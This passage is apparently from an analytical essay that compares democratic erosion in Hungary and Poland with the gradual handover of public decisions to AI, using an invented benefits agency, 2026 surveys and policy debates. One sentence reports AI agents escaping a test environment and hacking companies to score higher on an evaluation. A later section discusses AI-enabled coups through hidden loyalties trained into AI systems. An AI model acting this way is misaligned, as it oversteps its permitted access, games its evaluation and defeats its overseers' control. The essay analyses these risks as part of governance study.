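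The judges are the most difficult legacy, and no majority, however large, could remove the problem entirely. Since 2018 the politicised judicial council has helped appoint or promote more than 2,500 of them, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that some courts on which they sit are not lawfully established. Dismissing them all would punish many who had simply applied for a job. Annulling their judgments would reopen divorces, debts and criminal sentences that people have relied on for years. Leaving the judges and their judgments in place would reward the original breach.

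When the government lacked the votes to change a law, it sometimes bypassed that law. In December 2023 the culture minister used company law to dismiss the heads of public television and radio. The broadcaster had openly campaigned for Law and Justice, but even human rights lawyers who had opposed that party questioned the legal basis of the dismissals. The European Commission was more accommodating, and in February 2024 it cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because the government had promised reforms that the president could still block.

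### Restoring legality with a predecessor's powers

Hungary's government can change almost any rule lawfully, but it faces the same charge in a different form. It ended the terms of sitting officials by rewriting the constitution and removed judges by changing their retirement age, both methods that Fidesz had used. The resemblance grew when parliament chose András Baka to succeed Sulyok. Baka had been president of the Supreme Court until Orbán's constitution cut his term short in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that his removal had violated his rights.

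Sulyok said that removing officials this way "inflicts a deep wound on the constitutional values of democracy". Human Rights Watch objected that he had been denied due process. Even opponents of Fidesz could accept their argument, because if each new majority may dismiss the judges and presidents it inherits, fixed terms protect nobody, and a future leader like Orbán will have a recent precedent set by a democrat.

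Scheppele accepts that the dismissals breach the rule of law but defends them. On Democracy Paradox, she argues that a new government has about four years to dismantle a captured state and show results, and that those who leave loyalists in place tend to lose power before they finish. Eastern European countries also removed many officials after 1989, and human rights groups did not object. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the communists had not won competitive elections, whereas almost four in ten voters chose Fidesz in 2026. Although she defends the dismissals, Scheppele thinks some of the new laws are poorly drafted and finds the speed of change frightening.

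Poland's experience supports Scheppele's argument that waiting does harm. A strict rule that every official must serve a full term would have left Magyar facing a hostile president and court for years. But this doesn't show that every measure was necessary. Removing the head of a captured court makes other reforms possible, while the twelve-year limit on members of parliament repairs no institution and affects almost only the opposition.

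The dilemma resembles the closet-autocrat problem, since a sincere reformer and a new autocrat would both want to replace Orbán's appointees. Measures that an autocrat would avoid, such as the limit on Magyar's own time in office, are better evidence of sincerity. A change to the electoral law would be stronger evidence, because Tisza would give up the bonus that produced its supermajority. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Scheppele lists this change as one of three priorities, along with reforming the Constitutional Court and strengthening judicial checks. In early December Magyar announced a public debate on a new constitution.

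The new institutions faced their first real tests that same week. President Baka had asked the Constitutional Court to review a law on protecting state assets, and on 3 December it struck down several provisions. *Alkotmányellenesnek minősítette a vagyonvédelmi törvény több rendelkezését az Alkotmánybíróság* (Gábor, 2026), a report in a daily close to Fidesz, says the court accepted the law's aim but found that it restricted private investors' property rights too far. Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) gives nearly the opposite reason, that the law favoured private investors, but agrees that it failed. A president and a court that Tisza had reshaped were thus willing to stop one of its main projects, although one ruling is limited evidence.

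Fidesz then brought its own challenge to a law that lets the tax authority examine the wealth of politicians and their relatives. The party calls the law a tool for intimidating the opposition (Gábor, 2026, *Alkotmánybírósághoz fordult a Fidesz–KDNP az adóhatóság titkos eljárásai miatt*). The danger has a precedent under Fidesz's own government, when opposition supporters with businesses feared tax audits. Such a challenge requires a quarter of parliament, which Fidesz just exceeds with 52 seats and which the Socialists and greens did not have in 2012.

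## Would the causes of weak resistance carry over to AI-run institutions?

Hungarians who wanted to stop the erosion of their democracy knew which government they had to remove. In an AI-run institution, meaning a public body or firm where AI systems make or prepare most decisions, there may be no comparable group to remove. The officials who hand decisions to AI may have good reasons and no wish for power, so some of the causes that weakened resistance in democracies may not apply.

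An invented example helps test those causes one at a time. A benefits agency starts with 300 caseworkers, who together decide 4,200 claims a day and spend half an hour on each. Over ten years, the agency hands six tasks to AI.

| Year | What AI does | The agency's honest reason | What staff can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts letters | Claimants get clearer letters sooner | Every letter |
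| 2 | Ranks cases for review | Reviewers find more mistakes in the same hours | Every case they open, though they rarely open low-ranked ones |
| 4 | Decides simple claims | People with simple claims get paid in a day instead of five weeks | Every complex claim and a sample of simple ones |
| 6 | Decides all claims, with human sign-off | AI makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers | About one claim in ten |
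| 8 | Hears appeals | Claimants wait a week for a ruling instead of eight months | A sample of rulings, if anyone still knows how to judge them |
| 10 | Proposes the rules | AI can predict what each rule would cost | Whether decisions follow the rules |

In year 4 AI takes over 60 percent of claims, and 120 caseworkers handle the rest. In year 6 the agency keeps only 30 people to sign off on all 4,200 decisions, which leaves them three minutes for each. They can no longer check every result, but they could recheck a random tenth of the claims from scratch and still estimate the agency's error rate quite accurately.

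The agency loses that ability too once nobody on its staff can decide a difficult claim without AI. In the example, this happens unannounced sometime between years 6 and 8, as experienced people leave, and no single decision causes it.

The appeals step then hides the problem. Suppose AI wrongly refuses 6 percent of claims, or 252 a day, and half of those claimants appeal. An independent panel that spots 70 percent of the mistakes would correct 88 decisions a day. If the same AI hears the appeals and repeats most of its misreadings, it might correct only 13. The agency would then report that few appeals succeed, which would make its decisions look good.

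### How far governments have gone

The best-documented cases are near the start of this sequence. Many American states use predictive models to choose which cases to review in SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food (Chohlas-Wood 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in individual cases (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*).

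These states are under financial pressure. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a state whose payment errors reach 6 percent of benefits must generally pay at least 5 percent of the cost. The national error rate was 10.62 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, so a tool that reduces errors could protect claimants' access to benefits as well as state budgets.

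Chohlas-Wood simulated several ways of checking cases before payment. Choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI that points reviewers to specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a case file, a rate nobody has yet shown in practice. Such a system would also miss income that an applicant never reported.

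PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that other agencies use AI on unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. In Britain, the Home Office faces a possible investigation into its use of AI in asylum cases, according to PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026). Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs have promised that AI won't replace the people who process claims, but a member of Congress said the department's claims technology was giving some employees incorrect information, according to Robles's *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

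Albania has handed over much less to AI than it announced. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would "manage and award all public tenders", as The New Daily put it in *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025). But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times.

By August 2026, the plan was for Diella to "eventually" help evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). That November, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. According to the official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage while people keep making the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet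 publike* reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027.

### Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

The year 6 arrangement is safe only if the people who sign off decisions notice the wrong ones. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who advise SNAP applicants but do not decide claims. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult questions about the programme's rules, and most of them saw suggestions from a chatbot. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53 and 100 percent were right.

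Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49 percent of questions correctly. The most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points, a large benefit for applicants. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate than having no chatbot. On easy questions, which most could answer without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. Their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

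Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. This gives an honest manager a reason to remove the human check, because people who cannot tell good advice from bad may make an accurate system worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports similar evidence from an older experiment with 292 students, in which involving a person made people more willing to use automated advice but made their decisions less accurate.

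Reviewers may find some mistakes harder to overrule than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the student's answers were right, so they could work out that the fair grade was 8 or, in another version, 2. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose grades that were 1.4 points from the fair one on average. The average error was 22 percent larger among teachers who thought AI had given the grade. When the grade was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference.

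If benefits staff behave like these teachers, they will be worst at correcting AI when it wrongly refuses someone. This extrapolates from teachers to benefits staff, but the teachers' task was much easier than reviewing a complex claim in three minutes. EU Policy Lab (2025) found a related weakness among hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed AI advice just as often whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

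Training can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people told the AI could be wrong adopted less of its bias, and 93 percent of them noticed errors, compared with 82 percent of those who weren't warned. But identifying which claimants a system has wronged is harder than noticing that it makes errors.

### Doubt about whether a step matters

This cause is likely to be stronger with AI. Voters facing a possible closet autocrat have to work out what the leader intends, and each suspicious step gives them some evidence. But if nobody at the benefits agency has a hidden aim, there is none to uncover. A manager who would stop at year 4 takes the same first steps, for the same reasons, as one who would go on to year 10, and perhaps neither knows in advance where they will stop.

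People would have to judge the combined effect of the steps, and single decisions may reveal little about it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that institutions can suffer even when every AI system is helpful and follows policy. One danger it describes is "unauditable authority", where opaque systems, the number of decisions and limited access to information overwhelm the people who are supposed to provide oversight.

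Some of the doubt is also easier to resolve when officials are not seeking power, because they have less reason to hide error rates or silence critics. A proper audit could then settle questions that Hungarians argued about for years. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a system that scored welfare applications for fraud risk, and it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. After criticism from researchers, lawyers and campaigners, the city suspended it in 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). This correction came at the equivalent of year 2, when the city still had staff who could assess applications without the system.

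However, some people will have motives worth uncovering. A supplier may exaggerate its product's accuracy, and a minister may want a system that refuses more claims. Albanian prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging by senior officials at the agency that built Diella, although the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development.

### Disagreement about where the line lies

Americans agree more on a limit for AI than on what counts as an attack on democracy. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). More than 73 percent of respondents in a Johns Hopkins University poll wanted a legal right to deal with a person in places such as courts and benefits offices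 (The Independent, *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, 2026). Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 81 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

But the agency can respect this limit on paper. In year 6 a person still signs every decision, so people who object to AI making the final decision may see no violation. Others would say the agency crossed the line when it cut the time for each claim to three minutes. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight, describes as mistaken the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system. Hungary's Constitutional Court similarly remained in place while Fidesz took away much of its power.

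A more exact rule would make violations easier to recognise. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. In GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, a British public servant argues that the real safeguard is what the reviewer can see, check and stop.

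Views also differ between people who depend on the agency and those who don't. The Max Planck Society summarises surveys in which more than 3,200 people in Britain and the United States chose between waiting for a human decision and getting a faster one from AI with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. Many accepted small losses of accuracy to save time, but benefit claimants objected to AI much more than others did.

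*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* found that people who did not claim benefits overestimated how far claimants would trust AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. It warns that welfare systems could end up serving the preferences of the larger, better-understood group. For the invented agency, this suggests that the people most likely to notice harm would have trouble persuading everyone else that it matters. Overall, people would probably disagree less than in an eroding democracy over whether there should be a limit, but about as much over whether someone has crossed it.

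### Gains that outweigh procedure

Supporters of a backsliding leader may accept damage to the courts because they want the leader's policies. People could accept less human control over benefit decisions for a similar reason, and the gains from AI may be larger and more widely shared. Suppose the agency's caseworkers wrongly refused 10 percent of claims and AI cut that to 6 percent. Without the handover, another 168 people a day would wrongly lose their benefits. The handover would be right if an independent audit confirmed those figures and the agency could still find and correct the remaining mistakes.

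Transferring authority to AI can itself help the public, which is a major difference from most democratic erosion. Voters may like what a leader does with a packed court, but the packing itself rarely makes the court fairer to the people who appear before it. Someone who treated every transfer of authority to AI as erosion would therefore block some beneficial changes.

General-purpose models do not yet seem accurate enough for the later steps. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) reports that the best score in October 2026 on a test of how well they answer people's questions about SNAP was 77 percent, up from 68 percent in a study published in June. An agency that is right to wait this year may therefore have good reason to go ahead soon.

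Weaker and stronger models mostly had trouble with the same kinds of questions. An agency could use this to decide which claims to leave to people. The pattern also suggests that a second model might miss many of the first one's mistakes, though Vals AI did not test models as reviewers.

Party loyalty, by contrast, will probably protect AI less than it protects politicians. A voter can oppose AI decisions on benefits without helping a rival party into office. In Yeung's experiment, people readily voted to remove a governor when they did not have to choose a successor. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

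But attitudes to AI differ by party. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had almost exactly reversed, to 44 and 56 percent. The presidency had changed parties in between, and Americans' tolerance of norm violations also depends partly on which party holds it. The survey cannot show whether the change of president explains the reversal. If it does, a party whose president promoted AI-run agencies might come to defend them.

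### Consent bought by good service

Fidesz won consent partly through threats. Such threats are likely to be weaker or absent at an honestly run agency, where nobody has a reason to tell claimants they will lose their benefits if they criticise AI. Claimants may still hesitate to complain about an agency they depend on, but that is also true when people make the decisions.

Consent based on good results could be stronger under AI-run institutions. A person who gets the right payment in a day has little reason to ask whether anyone could still overrule the system. The poor performance that turned Hungarians against Fidesz might never come. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an economy where growth is high and people stay wealthy but lose their say in how the economy uses its resources.

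Good service is not guaranteed, however. In a British poll reported in Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*, nearly a third of respondents said digitisation had worsened the problem of having to repeat information to public services, while about a fifth said it had eased it. Many people in the Max Planck surveys also said they would prefer a human caseworker even if AI were just as fast and accurate. So good performance may not be enough to win consent, at least while people can remember services run by humans.

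### Changing expectations

Americans have not become more confident in AI as more of them have used it. The share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in summer 2026, but overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. These figures show no habituation, but they cover less than two years, which is too short to rule it out.

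Using AI seems to make people feel better informed about it than they are. Among people who used AI every day, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how it works. But when asked whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, they got 49 percent right, almost the same as everyone else.

One poll found far more willingness to hand over power. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 41 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions when asked to suppose that AI continued to improve. The question mentioned no safeguards or risks, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, helped commission the poll. The result is weak evidence of what young people would accept in practice, but it suggests that support could grow if they came to see AI as more competent than politicians.

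Expectations may change faster inside the agency than among the public. A reviewer hired in year 7 has never decided a claim without AI and may treat its answer as the normal starting point. The agency's expectations can shift this way even if no individual's do, because new staff replace those who remember the old standard. This is an inference, since none of the review experiments followed an office for several years. Changing expectations are therefore probably a strong cause of weak resistance within institutions, but an uncertain one among the public.

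### Growing dependence

Dependence is the cause most likely to be stronger with AI. An elected leader has to capture a court or an electoral commission to become harder to remove, whereas an agency can become dependent on AI just by not replacing people who retire.

Budget cuts can speed up the loss of human checks. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop because of cuts. The official was not describing a plan to let AI decide SNAP claims, but the remark shows that an agency can lose its human check for lack of staff, even if no one has decided that the check is unnecessary.

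Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills even before AI can fully replace them, because few will train for a job that seems likely to disappear. This anticipatory disinvestment, as they call it, would make the next handover to AI more attractive, since an agency would have fewer competent people to compare with AI. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans anyone from obstructing or disabling the mechanisms for human control of AI. The World Economic Forum takes this to imply that an organisation might break the law by letting human judgement decline.

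In the invented agency, the longer the decline continues, the longer it takes to restore the staff. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, who can then train others. In year 4, the 120 remaining caseworkers could restore the original staff of 300 within a year. The 30 reviewers left in year 6 would need more than two years. If only five people could still decide a difficult claim by year 8, they would need more than three.

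Claimants could not wait that long. In year 6 the reviewers could decide only 420 of the 4,200 daily claims by themselves, and by year 8 the five remaining experts could decide only 70 a day. A minister who found a serious fault in the system at that point would have to keep using it or stop paying almost everyone who applied.

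## Would the means of correction carry over to AI-run institutions?

Hungary's voters had an opposition party ready to govern, but a minister who cannot switch off a faulty AI system has no replacement for it. Correction in democracies also relied on other things, and AI would affect each differently.

| What correction relied on | An example | What could play its part with AI |
|---|---|---|
| An election with an honest count | Hungary, 2026 | Voters elect politicians who promise to limit the system |
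| Officials and soldiers who can refuse | Peru, 2022 | Staff, suppliers or AI systems refuse unlawful orders |
| Mass non-cooperation | Bolivia, 2019 | People withhold something the institution still needs |
| Independent reporting | South Korea, 2016 | Outsiders test the system and publish the results |
| Outside pressure | EU money withheld from Poland | Courts, funders or other states insist on human control |
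| A rival organisation able to take over | Tisza in Hungary | Trained staff or another supplier |

### Elections and honest counts

Voters keep their legal power when an agency adopts AI. They can elect a government that orders the agency to stop using it, and an AI system has no nine-year term to protect it. Unlike removing Fidesz's judges, withdrawing an AI system also does no damage to the principle of fixed terms.

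But an election gives a new government only the authority to act, and it would still need people who can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to lose much of their meaning without anyone abolishing them. Politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and oversight boards might need more AI to check the answers. An honest vote count matters less if ministers from every party receive the same advice and have nobody who can question it.

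### Who could still refuse an order?

Pedro Castillo failed to dissolve Peru's Congress partly because the army would not help him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. A leader could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. A small group with sole access to the best AI would have help with planning and hacking that its opponents lacked.

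Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if all twenty officials in key posts obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 12 percent of the time. If obedient AI fills seventeen of the posts, only three people can refuse, and the chance of success rises to 73 percent. (Real officials watch one another, so a single refusal might start several more, or fear might keep everyone in line.)

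AI systems could also refuse to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train them not to assist coups and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. If one model filled all seventeen posts and reliably refused, it would be a stronger check than seventeen nervous officials. But this safeguard depends on who controls the model's training and updates, because altering the model could remove all seventeen refusals at once.

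For now, AI suppliers and their employees can refuse government demands, but a supplier's refusal achieves little if the government can find a willing competitor. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic would not let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist similar pressure, but both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

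### When a state no longer needs its people

Mass non-cooperation works because governments need the people who stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states do much of what they do for their citizens because they need their taxes, work and military service. For example, rulers expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

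If AI came to produce most of the economy's output and do most of the state's work, a government could fund and defend itself without most of its citizens. Suppose a government now raises 80 percent of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending, and a general strike halves those tax receipts. It loses 40 percent of its revenue and probably has to negotiate. If AI companies supplied 90 percent of the revenue and taxes on people's wages and spending supplied the rest, the same strike would cost the government 5 percent.

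The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers while asking little of ordinary citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Other researchers dispute this finding. Oil states also still need human police and clerks, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if a government needed almost no human workers.

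Pensioners are another partial counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the army, but governments court them because they vote, so the vote can protect people the state does not need. Pensioners also have working relatives, though, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. That support would be less reliable if hardly anyone worked.

Sharing AI profits through the state would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. Mayors in Hungary's public works programme could exploit that kind of dependence because they chose who got the work. A payment guaranteed to everyone by law would be harder to exploit, at least until a government changed the law.

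People may also have something new to withhold, because AI needs land, electricity and water. Communities have the most leverage before data centres are built. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among House Democrats. In September, President Trump backed rapid expansion of data centres despite local concerns, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

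### Testing, outside pressure and replacement

Independent scrutiny could work better on AI than on human officials. An auditor can give a copy of a benefits system ten thousand invented claims, then change only the claimants' nationality and see whether the decisions change, which nobody can do with a judge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations can control AI through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, without a person approving every decision. They also expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

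Their argument is strongest for an agency that gives auditors access and employs people who understand the results. The invented benefits agency lost those people between years 6 and 8. An outside body could keep its own experts, but it would need the money to pay them and the legal power to see the system.

The capable AI that Davidson expects people to have could also help them scrutinise a government, but so far governments seem to have the advantage. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Gultasli, the legal scholar Aziz Huq says that powerful central bodies are the main adopters of AI, and that the most significant public uses studied so far are in criminal law, social control and national security. He finds it very difficult to identify large-scale projects that use AI to help marginalised people in the courts. The American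 state relies on a few companies, such as Amazon for computing and Palantir for prediction. A claimant can use a chatbot to help appeal against one refusal, but not to inspect the system that refused thousands of other claimants.

Outside pressure had some effect on Hungary and Poland because the EU had money they wanted. A national government could similarly make funding for local agencies conditional on their keeping enough trained staff. Pressure between countries would be harder to organise. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to keep people in control could fall behind. The countries with the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence, and their governments would have little reason to press others to do better.

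An AI system is easier to replace than a captured court in one respect, because an agency that finds a fault can buy another company's system, perhaps within months. But the agency would still be AI-run, and the new system might share some of the old one's mistakes. To return decisions to people, the agency needs a reserve of staff who can make them.

Suppose the agency had kept 60 caseworkers who decided a fifth of all claims without AI. They would have stayed in practice, and the agency could have compared their decisions with the system's. If each could train two new colleagues a year, as in the earlier example, they could restore the original staff of 300 in about eighteen months, whereas the five experts left in year 8 would need more than three years.

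An opposition party survives between elections partly because its members want office. Nobody has a similar motive to keep 60 caseworkers whose work a machine could do for less, so they would be an obvious target for budget cuts. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps because the incentive to get around a limit grows with its cost.

### Could people lose relative power without being harmed?

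Some optimists accept that AI may do nearly all the work but expect people to stay in charge because they will own the companies. A retired person can live well on investments without working, and the law protects that property even though the rest of society could easily seize it. On this view, humanity could likewise live on the profits of an AI economy and keep voting on how to run it.

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital would be enough to keep humans in power. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics when industrialisation began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Factories and railways brought much higher returns than farmland. Investors could not easily buy a share of every promising new firm, and founders and managers kept much of the gain because they understood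 the business better.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen peacefully. Suppose people own 95 percent of all capital and AI systems that act for themselves control the other 5 percent. If people's capital grows by 5 percent a year and the AI systems' capital by 20 percent, then after thirty years people would be more than four times as rich but would own only about a quarter of the total.

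The example assumes that AI systems can own or control capital independently, which the law does not now allow. One reader of Millidge's essay objects that the aristocrats' position would have been much safer if their workers and managers had been wholly devoted to enriching them. AI that reliably served its owners would resemble such workers and managers, so people could keep most of their capital. This objection is convincing if developers can build such AI and it can compete with less obedient systems. It does not address how fairly people would share the capital.

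The optimists' other argument is that a smaller share need not harm anyone. Many aristocrats gained from industrialisation as individuals, and some became industrialists. Another reply to Millidge is that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others respond that this counts only the families who survived, and point to the French royal family and the rulers of Qing China. One commenter argues that sharing control with AI could be good in itself if AI systems' interests matter morally.

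The aristocrats who did well kept their property because states continued to enforce the law. They could also find useful work, and the people who gained power shared their basic needs. People in an AI-run economy might have neither useful work nor basic needs in common with those in power. The aristocrats' experience shows that losing relative power can be harmless, but it gives little assurance about a group that has nothing left to withhold.

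### What had governments done by December 2026?

Much of this depends on people setting limits before they lose their leverage, so the political response to AI in 2026 is useful evidence. People raised the alarm early. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on an evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across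 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answered that the industry should not regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead may gain if everyone slows down, so its warnings are hard to trust for the same reason that voters find an opposition party's warnings hard to trust. The employees' letter is more persuasive in this respect, because many of them stand to become very rich if their companies keep growing.

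In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a speed limit on using AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His organisation estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

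The White House obtained promises from AI companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several of them signed an accord that includes independent audits. In December six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Two weeks before the accord, civil society organisations had told the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards.

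Congress had passed no such standards by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members have since proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

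| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Several states require AI companies by law to publish their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports these laws but argues that transparency is no longer enough. The federal government can also act quickly under older powers. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This happened before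 the employees' letter, so it was not a response to their alarm. It also left the decision to officials' discretion, whereas the MONITOR Act would put a licensing system into law.

This record is weaker evidence about gradual loss of control than about sudden dangers from powerful models. A break-in by AI agents is easy to recognise as a threat, while a benefits agency might lose its last experienced caseworker without anyone outside noticing. The bills also focus on companies that develop the most advanced AI. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would stop an ordinary agency from letting its staff lose their skills.

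Public support for AI regulation is unusually broad. In a poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect until summer 2028.
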